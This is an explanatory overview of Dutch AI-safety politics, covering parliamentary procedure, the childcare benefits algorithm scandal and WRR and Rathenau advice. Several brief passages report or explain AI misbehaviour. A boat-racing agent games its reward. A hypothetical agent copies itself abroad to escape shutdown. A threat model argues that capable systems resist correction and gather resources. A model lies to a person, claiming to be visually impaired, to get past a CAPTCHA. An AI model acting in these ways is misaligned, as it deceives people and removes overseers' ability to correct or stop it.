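# AI Safety in the Netherlands: Academic Research, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Founding of PauseAI

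## The Dutch setting and the dispute over AI risk

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm that could follow if people lost control of it. Two Dutch organisations campaign on the possibility of AI ending human civilisation: the Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation set up in Amsterdam in May 2021, and PauseAI, a protest movement that began in Utrecht in 2023. Dutch members of parliament have tabled a series of resolutions on AI risk. Dutch universities do technical and philosophical work relevant to the problem, and they also employ academics who think the campaigners' first premise is wrong. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, had already made algorithms a political subject in the Netherlands.

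### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone is a clear example. A nuclear war that killed half the world's population would be the worst event in history, but it would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might qualify, even if it killed few people.

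Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, whereas an AGI would be a single system that could do the work of a tax lawyer, a chemist and a translator about as well as the people who now do it. Definitions differ, so people can disagree about how close AGI is even when they are looking at the same system. Someone who counts the tasks it can do may think AGI is close, while someone who requires a machine to think as people think may call AGI impossible.

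AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend or value. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for points, so it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and got a high score without ever finishing.

Dutch politicians have used "alignment" more loosely. In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, the MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) described it as developing AI applications in line with our norms and values, and treated alignment research as the same thing as AI safety research. By that definition, a fraud-detection program that does exactly what its owner wants is misaligned if it singles out people with a foreign nationality, though it may still be aligned with its owner in the engineers' sense. A politician who votes for alignment research could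 therefore be concerned about programs that don't do what their owners want, or about programs that violate society's norms and values.

AI safety covers both research and policy. A developer practises it by testing a new model before release and withholding it if it gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. This would happen if, for example, an AI agent copied itself from its developer's servers to rented machines in several other countries, so that switching off the original did not stop the copies.

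### Two views of where the danger lies

The argument that AI could escape human control starts from the fact that the leading companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including programming, planning and persuasion. Engineers train these systems by rewarding outputs that look good, rather than writing in their goals line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell from a system's internals what it would pursue in circumstances that the training never covered. Such a system could end up with a goal slightly different from the intended one, as the boat program did. For almost any goal, being switched off is an obstacle, while money, computing power and access to other machines are a help. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to resist correction and gather resources, even without malice or consciousness. If a weak system behaves this way,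 its developers notice and retrain it. If the system plans and persuades better than they do, they might fail to notice or fail to stop it, and they could not then go back and repair the mistake, which is what makes the fault an existential risk.

The rival view is that attention should go to the harms AI causes now. Authorities use software to decide whom to investigate for fraud, employers use it to sift applicants and police forces use it to recognise faces, and the errors mostly harm people with little means of objecting. In these cases the software is under an institution's control and does what it was bought to do, so the remedy lies in law, oversight and the power to appeal. Critics of this kind usually doubt that AGI is near, or that the term means anything definite. Many also object on political grounds that talk of superhuman machines makes AI companies' products sound powerful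 and shifts the blame for damage from the people who deploy a system to the system itself.

Some people worry about both algorithmic discrimination and existential risk, so the dispute is mostly over which should take priority. Campaigners on existential risk tend to argue that concern for one need not reduce concern for the other, and that some measures, such as outside audits or a duty to report incidents, would help with both. Their critics reply that parliamentary time and research budgets are fixed in any given year. The dispute reflects a deeper disagreement about evidence. Algorithmic discrimination has case files and victims who can testify, whereas loss of control on the scale campaigners fear has not happened, so the case for it rests on argument and extrapolation from smaller failures. Whether that weakness is decisive depends on whether one thinks a government can safely wait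 for a first example.

### How the House of Representatives works

The House of Representatives, or Tweede Kamer, is the directly elected chamber of the Dutch parliament. Voters choose its 150 members every four years, or sooner if a government falls, and the parties then negotiate a coalition, according to the Electoral Council's *Elections of the House of Representatives*. Since 1917 parties have received seats in proportion to their votes, which allows for many smaller parties, according to the House of Representatives' *Standing for election*.

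The election of 29 October 2025 shows how small a party can be and still win a seat. The *Proces-verbaal van het centraal stembureau met de uitslag van de verkiezing* (2025), the official record of the result published in the Staatscourant, lists 10,571,990 valid votes for candidates. Divided among 150 seats, that is about 70,480 votes per seat, or two-thirds of one per cent of the total. Parties received one seat for each full 70,480 votes they had won, which filled 139 seats. The other 11 were assigned one at a time by the D'Hondt method, which gives each seat to the party that would have the most votes per seat after receiving it. Of the 27 lists that stood, 15 won seats. Volt, a party with branches across Europe, won one seat with 116,468 votes, or 1.1 per cent.

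The Netherlands has no electoral threshold beyond the votes needed to win one seat. On Elections' *Netherlands*, part of a guide to how countries elect their parliaments, compares it with Israel, which also treats the whole country as one district but requires a list to win 3.25 per cent of the vote. Under the Israeli rule, the votes cast in 2025 would have given no seats to eight of the 15 successful lists, which together hold 22. Some of their voters would no doubt have chosen differently under such a rule. A new Dutch party must pay a deposit and collect declarations of support in each electoral district before it can stand.

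Low barriers produce a fragmented House. In the 2025 election, the three largest lists together won 74 seats, two short of a majority. By June 2026, 17 parties, groups and single members held the 150 seats, according to the House of Representatives' *Distribution of seats Plenary Hall* (2026).

A motion is a short resolution, usually one in which the House asks the government to do something. The House of Representatives' *The right to propose motions* describes the standard wording, in which the House, having heard the deliberations and stated its considerations, requests the government to act and proceeds to the orders of the day. Under the Rules of Procedure that the Tweede Kamer (2026) had in force in June 2026, any member speaking in a debate may table motions on its subject, alone or with others. The member reads the text aloud and hands in a signed copy. An older rule required four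 other members to support a motion before the House could deal with it. A working group of the Tweede Kamer proposed scrapping that requirement, the Tweede Kamer (2021) adopted revised Rules on 25 February of that year, and the current Rules no longer contain it. Volt's single member can therefore put a motion on AI before the House alone, but needs a majority to pass it.

Much of the House's detailed work happens in committees, but members may not table motions at an ordinary committee debate with a minister. A member who took part and wants to table one has to request a follow-up debate in the full chamber, where each party gets two minutes, including time to read out its motions. Such follow-ups made up 280 of the 439 plenary debates in 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's annual statistics, *Staat van de Kamer 2025* (2026). The House votes on motions by show of hands unless a member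 demands a roll call. The member who tabled a motion can have the vote postponed, but the motion normally lapses if the House has not voted on it by its first sitting after twelve weeks.

The House routinely adopts motions. Members tabled 4,440 in 2025, about thirty per seat, and the House adopted 2,373 of the 3,888 it voted on, or 61 per cent. In 2023, when Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled hers, the share was 55 per cent. The Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van het Reglement van Orde* (2025) records a debate on limiting motions on 30 January 2025, in which a speaker quoted a complaint that members sometimes tabled virtually identical texts, along with advice that one or two motions per party ought to be enough. A majority for a motion on AI risk therefore shows that enough parties found the request acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they cared much about it.

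The government may decline to carry out any motion except a motion of no confidence, which requires a minister or the whole cabinet to resign, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Parliament's rights and duties*. Before the vote, the responsible minister gives a verdict on each motion. Since 19 November 2024, ministers have had five verdicts to choose from under the Tweede Kamer's *beoordelingskader voor moties* (2024). A minister who has no objection to a motion and thinks it adds something leaves it to the House, while one who objects to its substance advises against it. A minister calls a motion "superfluous" if it repeats existing policy, "untimely" if it comes too early or addresses the wrong minister, and "unacceptable" if its adoption could lead the minister or the cabinet to resign.

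Before that change, ministers also advised against motions for reasons unrelated to their content, so a negative verdict on an AI motion from 2023 could mean that the minister disliked the idea or only the timing. Under the same framework, adopted motions have slightly more force than they do in law. If the House adopts a motion that the cabinet advised against on substance, the cabinet must report, unprompted and as soon as possible, on how it is carrying the motion out. A minister who fully agrees with a motion can offer to take it over, and if no member present objects, the House does not vote on it.

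A parliamentary committee can invite people from outside parliament to a round table to exchange views on a set subject, or to a hearing to answer its questions. They can also present petitions. Campaigners on all kinds of issues presented 176 in 2025 and a record 195 in 2024.

### Four public bodies

The Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) is an independent body that advises the government on long-term questions. The Rathenau Instituut is a public institute that studies the effects of technology on society and informs parliament about them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, enforces privacy law and can fine companies and government departments that break it. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funds research at universities and institutes with public money. In her motion, Dekker-Abdulaziz cited an earlier warning by the WRR and suggested NWO as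 a place where the government might encourage safety research.

### Dates

- 17 December 2020: A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), its report on the childcare benefits scandal.
- 15 January 2021: The cabinet of Mark Rutte resigned over the scandal.
- May 2021: The Existential Risk Observatory started in Amsterdam.
- November 2021: The WRR published *Opgave AI*, its main report on artificial intelligence.
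- 28 March 2023: Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled her motion on AI safety research.
- Spring 2023: PauseAI started in Utrecht.
- February 2024: A second parliamentary committee, which had investigated fraud policy and public services, presented *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). It passed harsh judgement on every branch of the state, the House included, as the Tweede Kamer (2025) acknowledged in its review of the year.
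- 3 June 2025: The cabinet of Dick Schoof fell after 337 days.
- 29 October 2025: Voters elected a new House.
- November 2025: The foreign minister, David van Weel, announced at a conference in Eindhoven that the Netherlands would draw up an international AI strategy, according to IO+'s *Netherlands to draft an AI strategy to shape global governance* (2025), published on the 13th.
- 3 July 2026: Three ministers sent the strategy to the House. In the Government of the Netherlands' *International AI Strategy* (2026) the stated challenges are competitiveness, Dutch sovereignty in AI, and responsible and safe use. When it announced the strategy, the Government of the Netherlands named as shared risks Europe's dependence on a few foreign providers, attacks on digital infrastructure, and disinformation. Loss of control was not on the list.

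## The childcare benefits scandal and the politics of algorithms

Years before the House of Representatives voted on AI alignment, its members were arguing about a much simpler program, which the tax authority used to score parents' applications for childcare benefit. The state introduced this benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study. They pay a registered day-care centre, and the state reimburses a third of the bill for families with high incomes and up to 96 per cent for those with low ones. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates afterwards what the family was entitled to, so parents can end up owing money they have already passed on to the day-care centre.

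Worried about fraud, the government enforced the rules more and more harshly from 2011. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority also had to show that its new methods of detecting fraud recovered enough money to cover their costs. Officials therefore had a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not a parent had done anything wrong.

### From a risk score to a debt

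The tax authority adopted its risk-classification model in 2013. Amnesty International reconstructed how it worked, mainly from an investigation by the data protection authority, the AP. The developers built the model by comparing past applications that had turned out correct with incorrect ones. It used several dozen risk factors, and each factor that applied to a new application added one or more points to its risk score, depending on the factor's weight. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model was also partly self-learning, so it could change with new examples without a programmer writing the changes.

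The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for manual review and immediately stopped the parents' payments. The official received the score but no explanation of it. Parents then had to send more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, but when they asked what was wrong or missing, the tax authority often did not answer.

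One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". If two parents sent in otherwise identical applications, the one without Dutch citizenship got the higher score. The government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This is true only in the sense that the model did not distinguish between, say, Moroccans and Germans. It still treated foreigners as a greater risk than Dutch citizens.

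A model built this way can also reinforce old prejudices. If officials have checked foreign parents more often in the past, they will have found more errors among them, and a model trained on those results will send still more foreign parents for checking. Amnesty International's summary of the findings, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), calls this a "discriminatory loop".

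Officials also discriminated without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they used a database search to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

A high score did not by itself create a debt. The official who reviewed the file could label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. A missing signature on the day-care contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share of the costs, was enough for the tax authority to stop the benefit and reclaim everything it had paid.

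An invented case shows what this meant. A single mother on a low income has two children in day care, which costs €15,000 a year. The benefit covers 96 per cent of that, or €14,400, and she has to pay the other €600 herself. By the end of the year she has paid only €400. Because she is €200 short, the tax authority decides that she has not met the conditions, sets her benefit for the year at zero and demands the full €14,400 back. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the unpaid part of the bill, it would have demanded €192.

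A high-income family with the same childcare bill and the same €200 missing would have had to repay about €5,000. The rule therefore hit poor families hardest, because they had received the most in benefits.

If the tax authority labelled a parent a fraudster, and she had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, it automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking her intent. Parents with this label lost the right to repay in instalments, so the mother in this example would owe €14,400 at once, or €43,200 if the tax authority found the same fault in three successive years. The former head of the tax authority acknowledged in a written statement, *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (Uijlenbroek, 2020), that repayments sometimes ran to tens of thousands of euros and had pushed families into poverty.

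Some parents lost their jobs or homes, some marriages broke up, and the authorities took some children into care. In September 2026 the cabinet was still reporting to the House on help for those children, in a letter reproduced by 1848.nl as *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026).

### Victims and costs

By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The number of recognised victims is well above the 26,000 falsely accused families mentioned in IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, partly because the state also compensates parents who suffered under the harsh rules but were never accused of fraud.

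For material damage, a recognised parent receives 25 per cent of the amount she wrongly lost. For distress, she receives €500 for every half-year between the first bad news about her benefit and the decision on her case. If the mother in the invented case waited ten years, these two items would come to €3,600 and €10,000. With the original €14,400 added, the total would be €28,000, so she would receive the minimum of €30,000. About 60 per cent of recognised parents received that minimum. The average was €40,418, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.

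The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, the state secretary told MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Just over €1.7 billion of this was compensation under the two main schemes. The operation also pays off debts, compensates further damage, and supports children and former partners. The agency that runs it had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time employees at the end of 2025. The total budget is €11.3 billion.

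The compensation process has repeated some of the original faults. The agency rejected 14,805 parents after a quick first check, then recognised them as victims after a full assessment. They make up about a third of all the victims it finally recognised. Courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. Compensation for further damage is also slow. In September 2026 the foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month, and the state secretary, Sandra Palmen, said it needed to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026).

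### The inquiries

In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the WRR, warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The affair came to wide public attention only in 2018.

The AP's investigation, published in July 2020, found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, both in the risk model and in its searches for organised fraud. The AP fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of people officials suspected of fraud. Both fines transferred money from one part of the state to another.

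The House had meanwhile set up a committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, with members from eight parties and groups, including Mark Rutte's own VVD. Its chairman, Van Dam (2020), recalled in his speech *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that its work had taken barely half a year. The committee reported its findings from hearings under oath in *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) on 17 December, and concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, the legislature and the courts, as the government acknowledged five days later in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020).

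The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In its formal response to the House that day, it admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. An election was already due that March, so the ministers lost two months in full office. Rutte returned as prime minister after the election.

In its October 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International concluded that the risk model amounted to racial profiling. It called for a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people as potential offenders, and for the state to stop using self-learning algorithms for decisions with legal or other major effects on people.

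The second parliamentary committee warned in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht*, that a similar scandal could happen again. One of the underlying conditions remains. More than six million households receive benefits, and the state still makes the monthly payments as advances on an entitlement that it settles later, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025).

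### How far the algorithm was to blame

Much of the harm would have happened without the risk model. Uijlenbroek dated the parents' troubles to 2010 to 2015, and the tax authority adopted the model only in 2013. The rule that turned a missing €200 into a debt of €14,400 came from the law and from how officials read it. The €3,000 threshold for assuming intent was an administrative shortcut simple enough to apply by hand, and officials used it to get through thousands of requests for payment in instalments more quickly.

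The courts could have stopped this. Appeals from parents eventually reached the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, which until October 2019 accepted the tax authority's view that the law required full repayment. It then ruled that the tax authority could reduce a benefit in proportion to the error. Parliament had not changed the relevant law in the meantime, so the law had never required the harsh reading that judges had endorsed for years.

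Amnesty International called the model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and did not claim that the model caused it.

The model did make matters worse by steering the checks towards foreigners and making them harder to contest, because even the official handling the case did not know why the parent had scored highly. Without the model, but with the same rules, officials would have picked parents at random or on their own suspicions, and those parents would still have lost everything over a small error. With the model but a proportionate rule, the mother in the example would have had to repay only €192, although her payments would still have stopped during the check and she could have lost the day-care place as a result. The severity therefore came mostly from the law and its interpretation, and the model helped determine who suffered.

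Later rulings confirm that discrimination was part of the affair, though they do not establish how much of it came from the model and how much from officials. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 complaints from individual parents. It found indirect discrimination on grounds of race in 27 cases, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Because these parents chose to complain, the proportion cannot be applied to all 43,753 victims.

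### SyRI and the new safeguards

The most important court ruling on algorithms in this period concerned a different program, SyRI (System Risk Indication). It let public bodies combine their records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, and used a risk model to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Municipalities had used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil-rights organisations took the state to court over it, joined by the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers.

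On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that a state may use data to fight fraud, but found SyRI too opaque to check. The state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, so people could not defend themselves and the court could not establish whether the program discriminated. The government did not appeal.

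The ruling came ten months before *Ongekend onrecht*, so it did not result from the parliamentary inquiry. Dutch lawyers and campaigners had already taken up the issue before the scandal brought down a cabinet. The argument over risk profiling continued after the ruling. Amnesty International (2026) used the Dutch system for detecting social fraud as an example in an assessment of how governments pick out potential offenders before any offence.

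Other safeguards followed the scandal more directly. In 2021 researchers at Utrecht University published a human-rights impact assessment for algorithms, commissioned by the interior ministry. It contains a long list of questions for officials to discuss before they start using a system. They have to state what problem the system should solve, which data it needs, which rights it affects and whether a less intrusive method would work. If the tax authority had completed such an assessment in 2013, officials would have had to justify in writing the inclusion of citizenship.

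In December 2022 the government opened a public algorithm register, a website on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Amnesty International had asked for one the year before. A full entry on the childcare model would have let journalists and lawyers see the citizenship factor years earlier, though parents would still not have learned how they had scored or why. When the register opened, public bodies had no legal duty to publish, so each decided what to disclose.

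In January 2023 the AP gained a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. Many Dutch regulators deal with algorithms in their own fields, such as health care or finance, and the department helps them agree on how to interpret the rules. It also looks for risks that affect several of these fields and reports on them regularly. It does not approve systems before a public body or company uses them.

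In 2025 the AP still focused mostly on systems people were already using. A week before the October election, it warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. In its tests, the chatbots had ranked either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than half of cases, regardless of the voter's views.

None of this creates a firm duty to check for discrimination. A state commission has developed a discrimination test for public bodies, and the National Coordinator against Discrimination and Racism wanted the government to make it compulsory. In 2026, five years after a cabinet resigned over the scandal, IamExpat reported that the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, had decided to keep the test voluntary.

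### The effect on AI-risk politics

The scandal may have made politicians more receptive to later warnings about advanced AI, because they had seen what happens when officials rely on a system they cannot explain and ignore the people who raise the alarm. It may instead have focused their attention on discrimination and wrongful decisions by public bodies, leaving little for a danger that has not yet materialised.

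Some evidence supports the first reading. Criticism of the tax authority's conduct crossed party lines. In the Tweede Kamer debate on the committee's report, Klaas Dijkhoff of the VVD said the conclusions were clear and people had suffered a great injustice. After that, an MP who asked for tighter control of algorithms no longer had to prove that they could do serious damage. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz is the best example of a link between the two subjects. In 2022, a year before her motion on AI safety research, she and Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks asked the government to make impact assessments compulsory before public bodies used algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them.

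This is one politician's record, however, and the timing doesn't fit especially well. The cabinet fell in January 2021, but Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled the safety motion in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Politicians in countries without a benefits scandal also became interested in advanced AI around then. The scandal may have made Dutch MPs more willing to listen, but ChatGPT is the more obvious reason the subject came up when it did.

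The second reading is better supported. Dekker-Abdulaziz described alignment as keeping AI in line with society's norms and values, a definition that fits the childcare model better than a system that escapes its developers' control. The government also did not include loss of control among the risks it named when it announced its international AI strategy in July 2026. The scandal alone cannot explain that omission, since the foreign dependence and cyberattacks that the government did name have little to do with childcare benefit. The scandal's influence is clearer in the safeguards. The impact assessment and the register are both designed for a public body that wants to use an algorithm on its citizens. A powerful model that an American company is still training falls outside both until a Dutch authority decides to use it.

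## What the WRR and the Rathenau Instituut advised

In June 2018 the cabinet asked the WRR how AI might affect public values such as privacy and equality. Thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries backed the request, according to oncologie.nu's *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI*. The WRR published *Opgave AI* in response in November 2021, ten months after the cabinet had resigned over the benefits scandal. The Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate sent the report to the House that December with a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021), which left the substantive reply to the next cabinet, partly because of the report's length and many recommendations. That reply, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, describes a trade mission of September 2022 as recent, so it came more than four years after the request.

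### AI as a system technology

In *Mission AI*, the English summary of the report, Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) begin by classifying AI as a "system technology", a term they coined for technologies that change society as a whole. Their other examples are the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer.

The WRR took the idea from economists, who speak of general-purpose technologies. These spread to many sectors, keep improving, and raise productivity when people combine them with other inventions and new ways of working. Electricity did all three, but factories gained little from it until they reorganised their work around it. The WRR wanted a separate term because economists mostly try to measure productivity, while it was more interested in how a technology and a society change each other.

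The WRR expected AI to follow the same pattern as electricity and the car, with slow adoption, effects that nobody can predict in detail and a growing role for the state. If it is right, a government cannot deal with AI in one law. The car was of little use without paved roads, petrol stations and repair shops. As more people drove, governments added safety standards, traffic rules and driving licences, although manufacturers protested.

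The comparison with earlier technologies is less helpful for the danger that an AI system could make plans or persuade people to leave it switched on, which none of those technologies could do. In its discussion of jobs, the WRR considered whether AI is a special case. New technologies have not so far caused lasting mass unemployment in advanced economies, but some people argue that AI could, because it might take over all human cognitive work. The WRR replied that AGI was not near. People who reject that forecast therefore have less reason to trust the WRR's comparison with electricity.

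### The five tasks and the cabinet's reply

From the history of the four older technologies, the WRR derived five tasks for society, and it made two recommendations to government for each.

Demystification means replacing exaggerated hopes and fears with a realistic picture. The WRR's example of exaggerated hope was the Dutch coronavirus app. The government rushed to develop it without seriously asking whether an app suited the problem, and it proved of little value. The WRR advised the government to make learning about AI an explicit aim, starting with small projects that officials can evaluate quickly, and to set up algorithm registers. The cabinet accepted both recommendations. It also promised that the register, which was voluntary when it opened, would eventually become compulsory for public bodies.

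Contextualisation is the work of making a technology function in practice. In 2021 self-driving cars worked better on motorways than in busy inner cities, so the WRR thought their future might depend as much on changes to roads as on the cars. No government can adapt every sector in this way, so the WRR advised choosing a few domains as an "AI identity" and mentioned agriculture as a possible choice for the Netherlands. The cabinet declined to choose domains, preferring to fund knowledge that many sectors could use. It said that the core value of the Dutch AI identity was human-centred AI.

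The WRR also wanted training and certification for people whose use of AI affects citizens' lives. It compared them to electricians, who need a licence, unlike people who switch on a lamp. The cabinet agreed that the interaction between people and machines needed attention but did not commit to a Dutch licence. It referred to the coming European AI Act, which would require users of high-risk systems to appoint competent people to oversee those systems.

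Engagement means giving people outside companies and government a say. In late nineteenth-century New York, for example, a scandal over electrocuted workers led to a movement for safer electricity. The WRR found that privacy groups were already following AI closely, but that organisations for patients, teachers, workers and people on low incomes were not. It advised the government to strengthen the latter organisations. It also recommended regular feedback between developers, users and the people a system affects, and said this should be compulsory wherever public bodies use AI for decisions with serious consequences, such as those on subsidies or fraud. The cabinet endorsed the advice on feedback, but relied on the draft AI Act and an existing guideline for public bodies. It cited the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, the agency that pays state pensions, which consults citizen panels of about 250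 people on its algorithms.

The fourth task, regulation, faces the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government knows too little about its effects to write good rules. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change because companies and users have built so much around it. The WRR compared the problem to spatial planning, in which governments use a long-term plan to decide where to put houses, roads and forests. It recommended a similar plan for the digital environment, along with laws to address three slow trends: growing surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the widening gap in AI skills between business and the public sector. The cabinet shared these concerns but saw no point in making broad choices in advance about how to regulate. It considered the European Union the most effective level for restraining large technology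 companies.

Positioning concerns relations with other countries. The WRR argued that no country had ever kept its lead in a system technology within its own borders, and that talk of an "AI race" wrongly implies that all countries have the same goal. It recommended "AI diplomacy", chiefly within the EU, and better defences against information warfare and the export of digital authoritarianism. The cabinet agreed with the WRR on cooperation and listed the export controls and investment screening it already had. It was reluctant to promise anything about how the annual threat assessments cover disinformation, because officials write these without political direction.

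In an eleventh recommendation, the WRR called for an AI coordination centre backed by a committee of ministers. According to the slides for the WRR's *Opgave AI*, the centre would monitor AI, help ministries make policy and put new developments on the political agenda, and it could publish an annual "State of AI in the Netherlands". The cabinet instead gave the work to a committee of senior civil servants it had set up in the summer of 2022, supported by regular meetings of all the ministries. This arrangement helps ministries share information, but it lacks the public role the WRR wanted. A motion to create the centre anyway failed in the Tweede Kamer, according to the official record of the votes, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023).

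### AGI as a myth, and the alignment warning

Prins and colleagues also sought to demystify fears about AI. They listed eight myths, one of which was that AI would soon reach human-level intelligence and then surpass it. They cited a poll in which leading AI scientists put this about eighty years away. They added that companies had staged their most impressive demonstrations in controlled conditions, and that chess is easy for computers while tasks people do without thinking, such as making sense of a picture, are hard.

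The WRR also called the idea that AI could turn against humanity a myth. It argued that desires and a will to power come from human biology, not from intelligence as such, so there is no reason to expect them in a machine.

This is a good reply to the scenario in *The Terminator*, which the WRR mentions, but a poor one to the campaigners, whose argument does not depend on AI having human desires. The boat-racing program, for example, pursued the wrong goal without having any such desires.

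The WRR accepted that AI can be very dangerous without evil intentions, but it saw that danger in simple systems that apply rules rigidly. It quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who says the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

The WRR's list of myths also included the claim that AI is a black box. The WRR argued that truly incomprehensible systems were rare and that the usual obstacles were poor documentation or a lack of legal access. That reasonably described the childcare benefits model, whose workings outsiders later reconstructed, but it does not fit large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two years after the WRR's advice, the Rathenau Instituut reported that even the developers of these models had only a limited understanding of how they worked.

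ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year after *Opgave AI*. In January 2023, *Artificial Intelligence is the new system technology* (WRR, 2023), which announced the English book, still presented AI as a successor to the steam engine. The voice-over in the animation accompanying the WRR's *Five tasks for embedding AI in society* (2023) recommends "puncturing unrealistic doomsday scenarios".

In her motion on safety research two months later, Dekker-Abdulaziz credited the WRR with an earlier warning about AI alignment, although none of the eleven recommendations mentions alignment. She did not name a passage. She may have been thinking of a more general warning, repeated on the WRR's *Artificial Intelligence* page, that without proper preparation society could be stuck with a technology "that does not serve our interests". This fits her broad definition of alignment, but it does not cover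 the risk that engineers might be unable to control what an AI system pursues, so the WRR is a weak authority to cite for technical safety research.

### The Rathenau Instituut on generative AI

After ChatGPT became famous, the Rathenau Instituut studied generative AI at the request of the interior ministry. Generative AI systems produce text, images or sound when a user asks for them. The institute published the study in Dutch as *Generatieve AI* in December 2023 and in English as *Generative AI* in March 2024. The study was a "scan", a short format introduced in 2023 to show politicians the main social issues raised by a new technology (Rathenau Instituut, 2024).

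The researchers interviewed experts, held workshops and searched scientific databases for literature on the ethical and social risks of generative AI. They sorted what they found by the public values at stake but did not rank the risks.

They grouped their concerns into three themes: safety, human development and justice. Safety covered breaches of privacy, discrimination, false information and deliberate misuse. They concluded that nobody could guarantee that a generative system would not discriminate, because developers had no reliable way to remove bias from so much training data. Human development covered the effects of chatbots on learning and grief. Students who let a chatbot write every essay may never learn to write one, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that imitates a dead relative helps anyone to grieve. Justice covered the use of artists' work without permission, energy consumption,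 job losses and the treatment of the badly paid workers who check disturbing output.

The institute thought the risks all put pressure on democracy. Generative AI makes disinformation easy to produce, and it gives a few companies more control over education, health care, journalism and science. Universities, for example, often cannot afford to train the most advanced models and have too little access to them to check the companies' claims.

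The study presents extinction as a subject on which experts disagree. A text box explains that some companies and experts warn of an existential risk because future systems might act on a large scale on goals that developers and users do not have in mind. Others consider AGI speculative and think such warnings distract from present harms. The institute does not take a side. In its discussion of safety, the study describes a model that needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the visual test websites use to keep out robots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a human with a visual impairment. According to the study, examples like this explain why some people fear that the long-term risk is existential.

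They also used "alignment" in more than one sense. In the text box it meant the problem of unintended goals, but elsewhere it covered training a model to avoid racist remarks, and whether a system respects public values and the law. A reader could find support there for almost any version of alignment research.

The Rathenau Instituut advised the government to make it possible to take harmful applications off the market, check that laws can cope with future developments, invest in international policy to influence technology companies, set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible AI, and encourage public debate on whether generative AI is desirable at all.

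The researchers saw several difficulties with the AI Act, which was still under negotiation when they wrote and would treat AI partly as a matter of product safety. An inspector can measure whether a smartphone's radiation stays below a limit, but there is no comparable measure of an acceptable risk of discrimination. Many developers also lack the human rights expertise to check their own products, and regulators would have many products to supervise. When the government considered a rapid response team that could "intervene" on generative AI, the institute asked what that would mean in practice and how the team would relate to the regulators and to democratic control.

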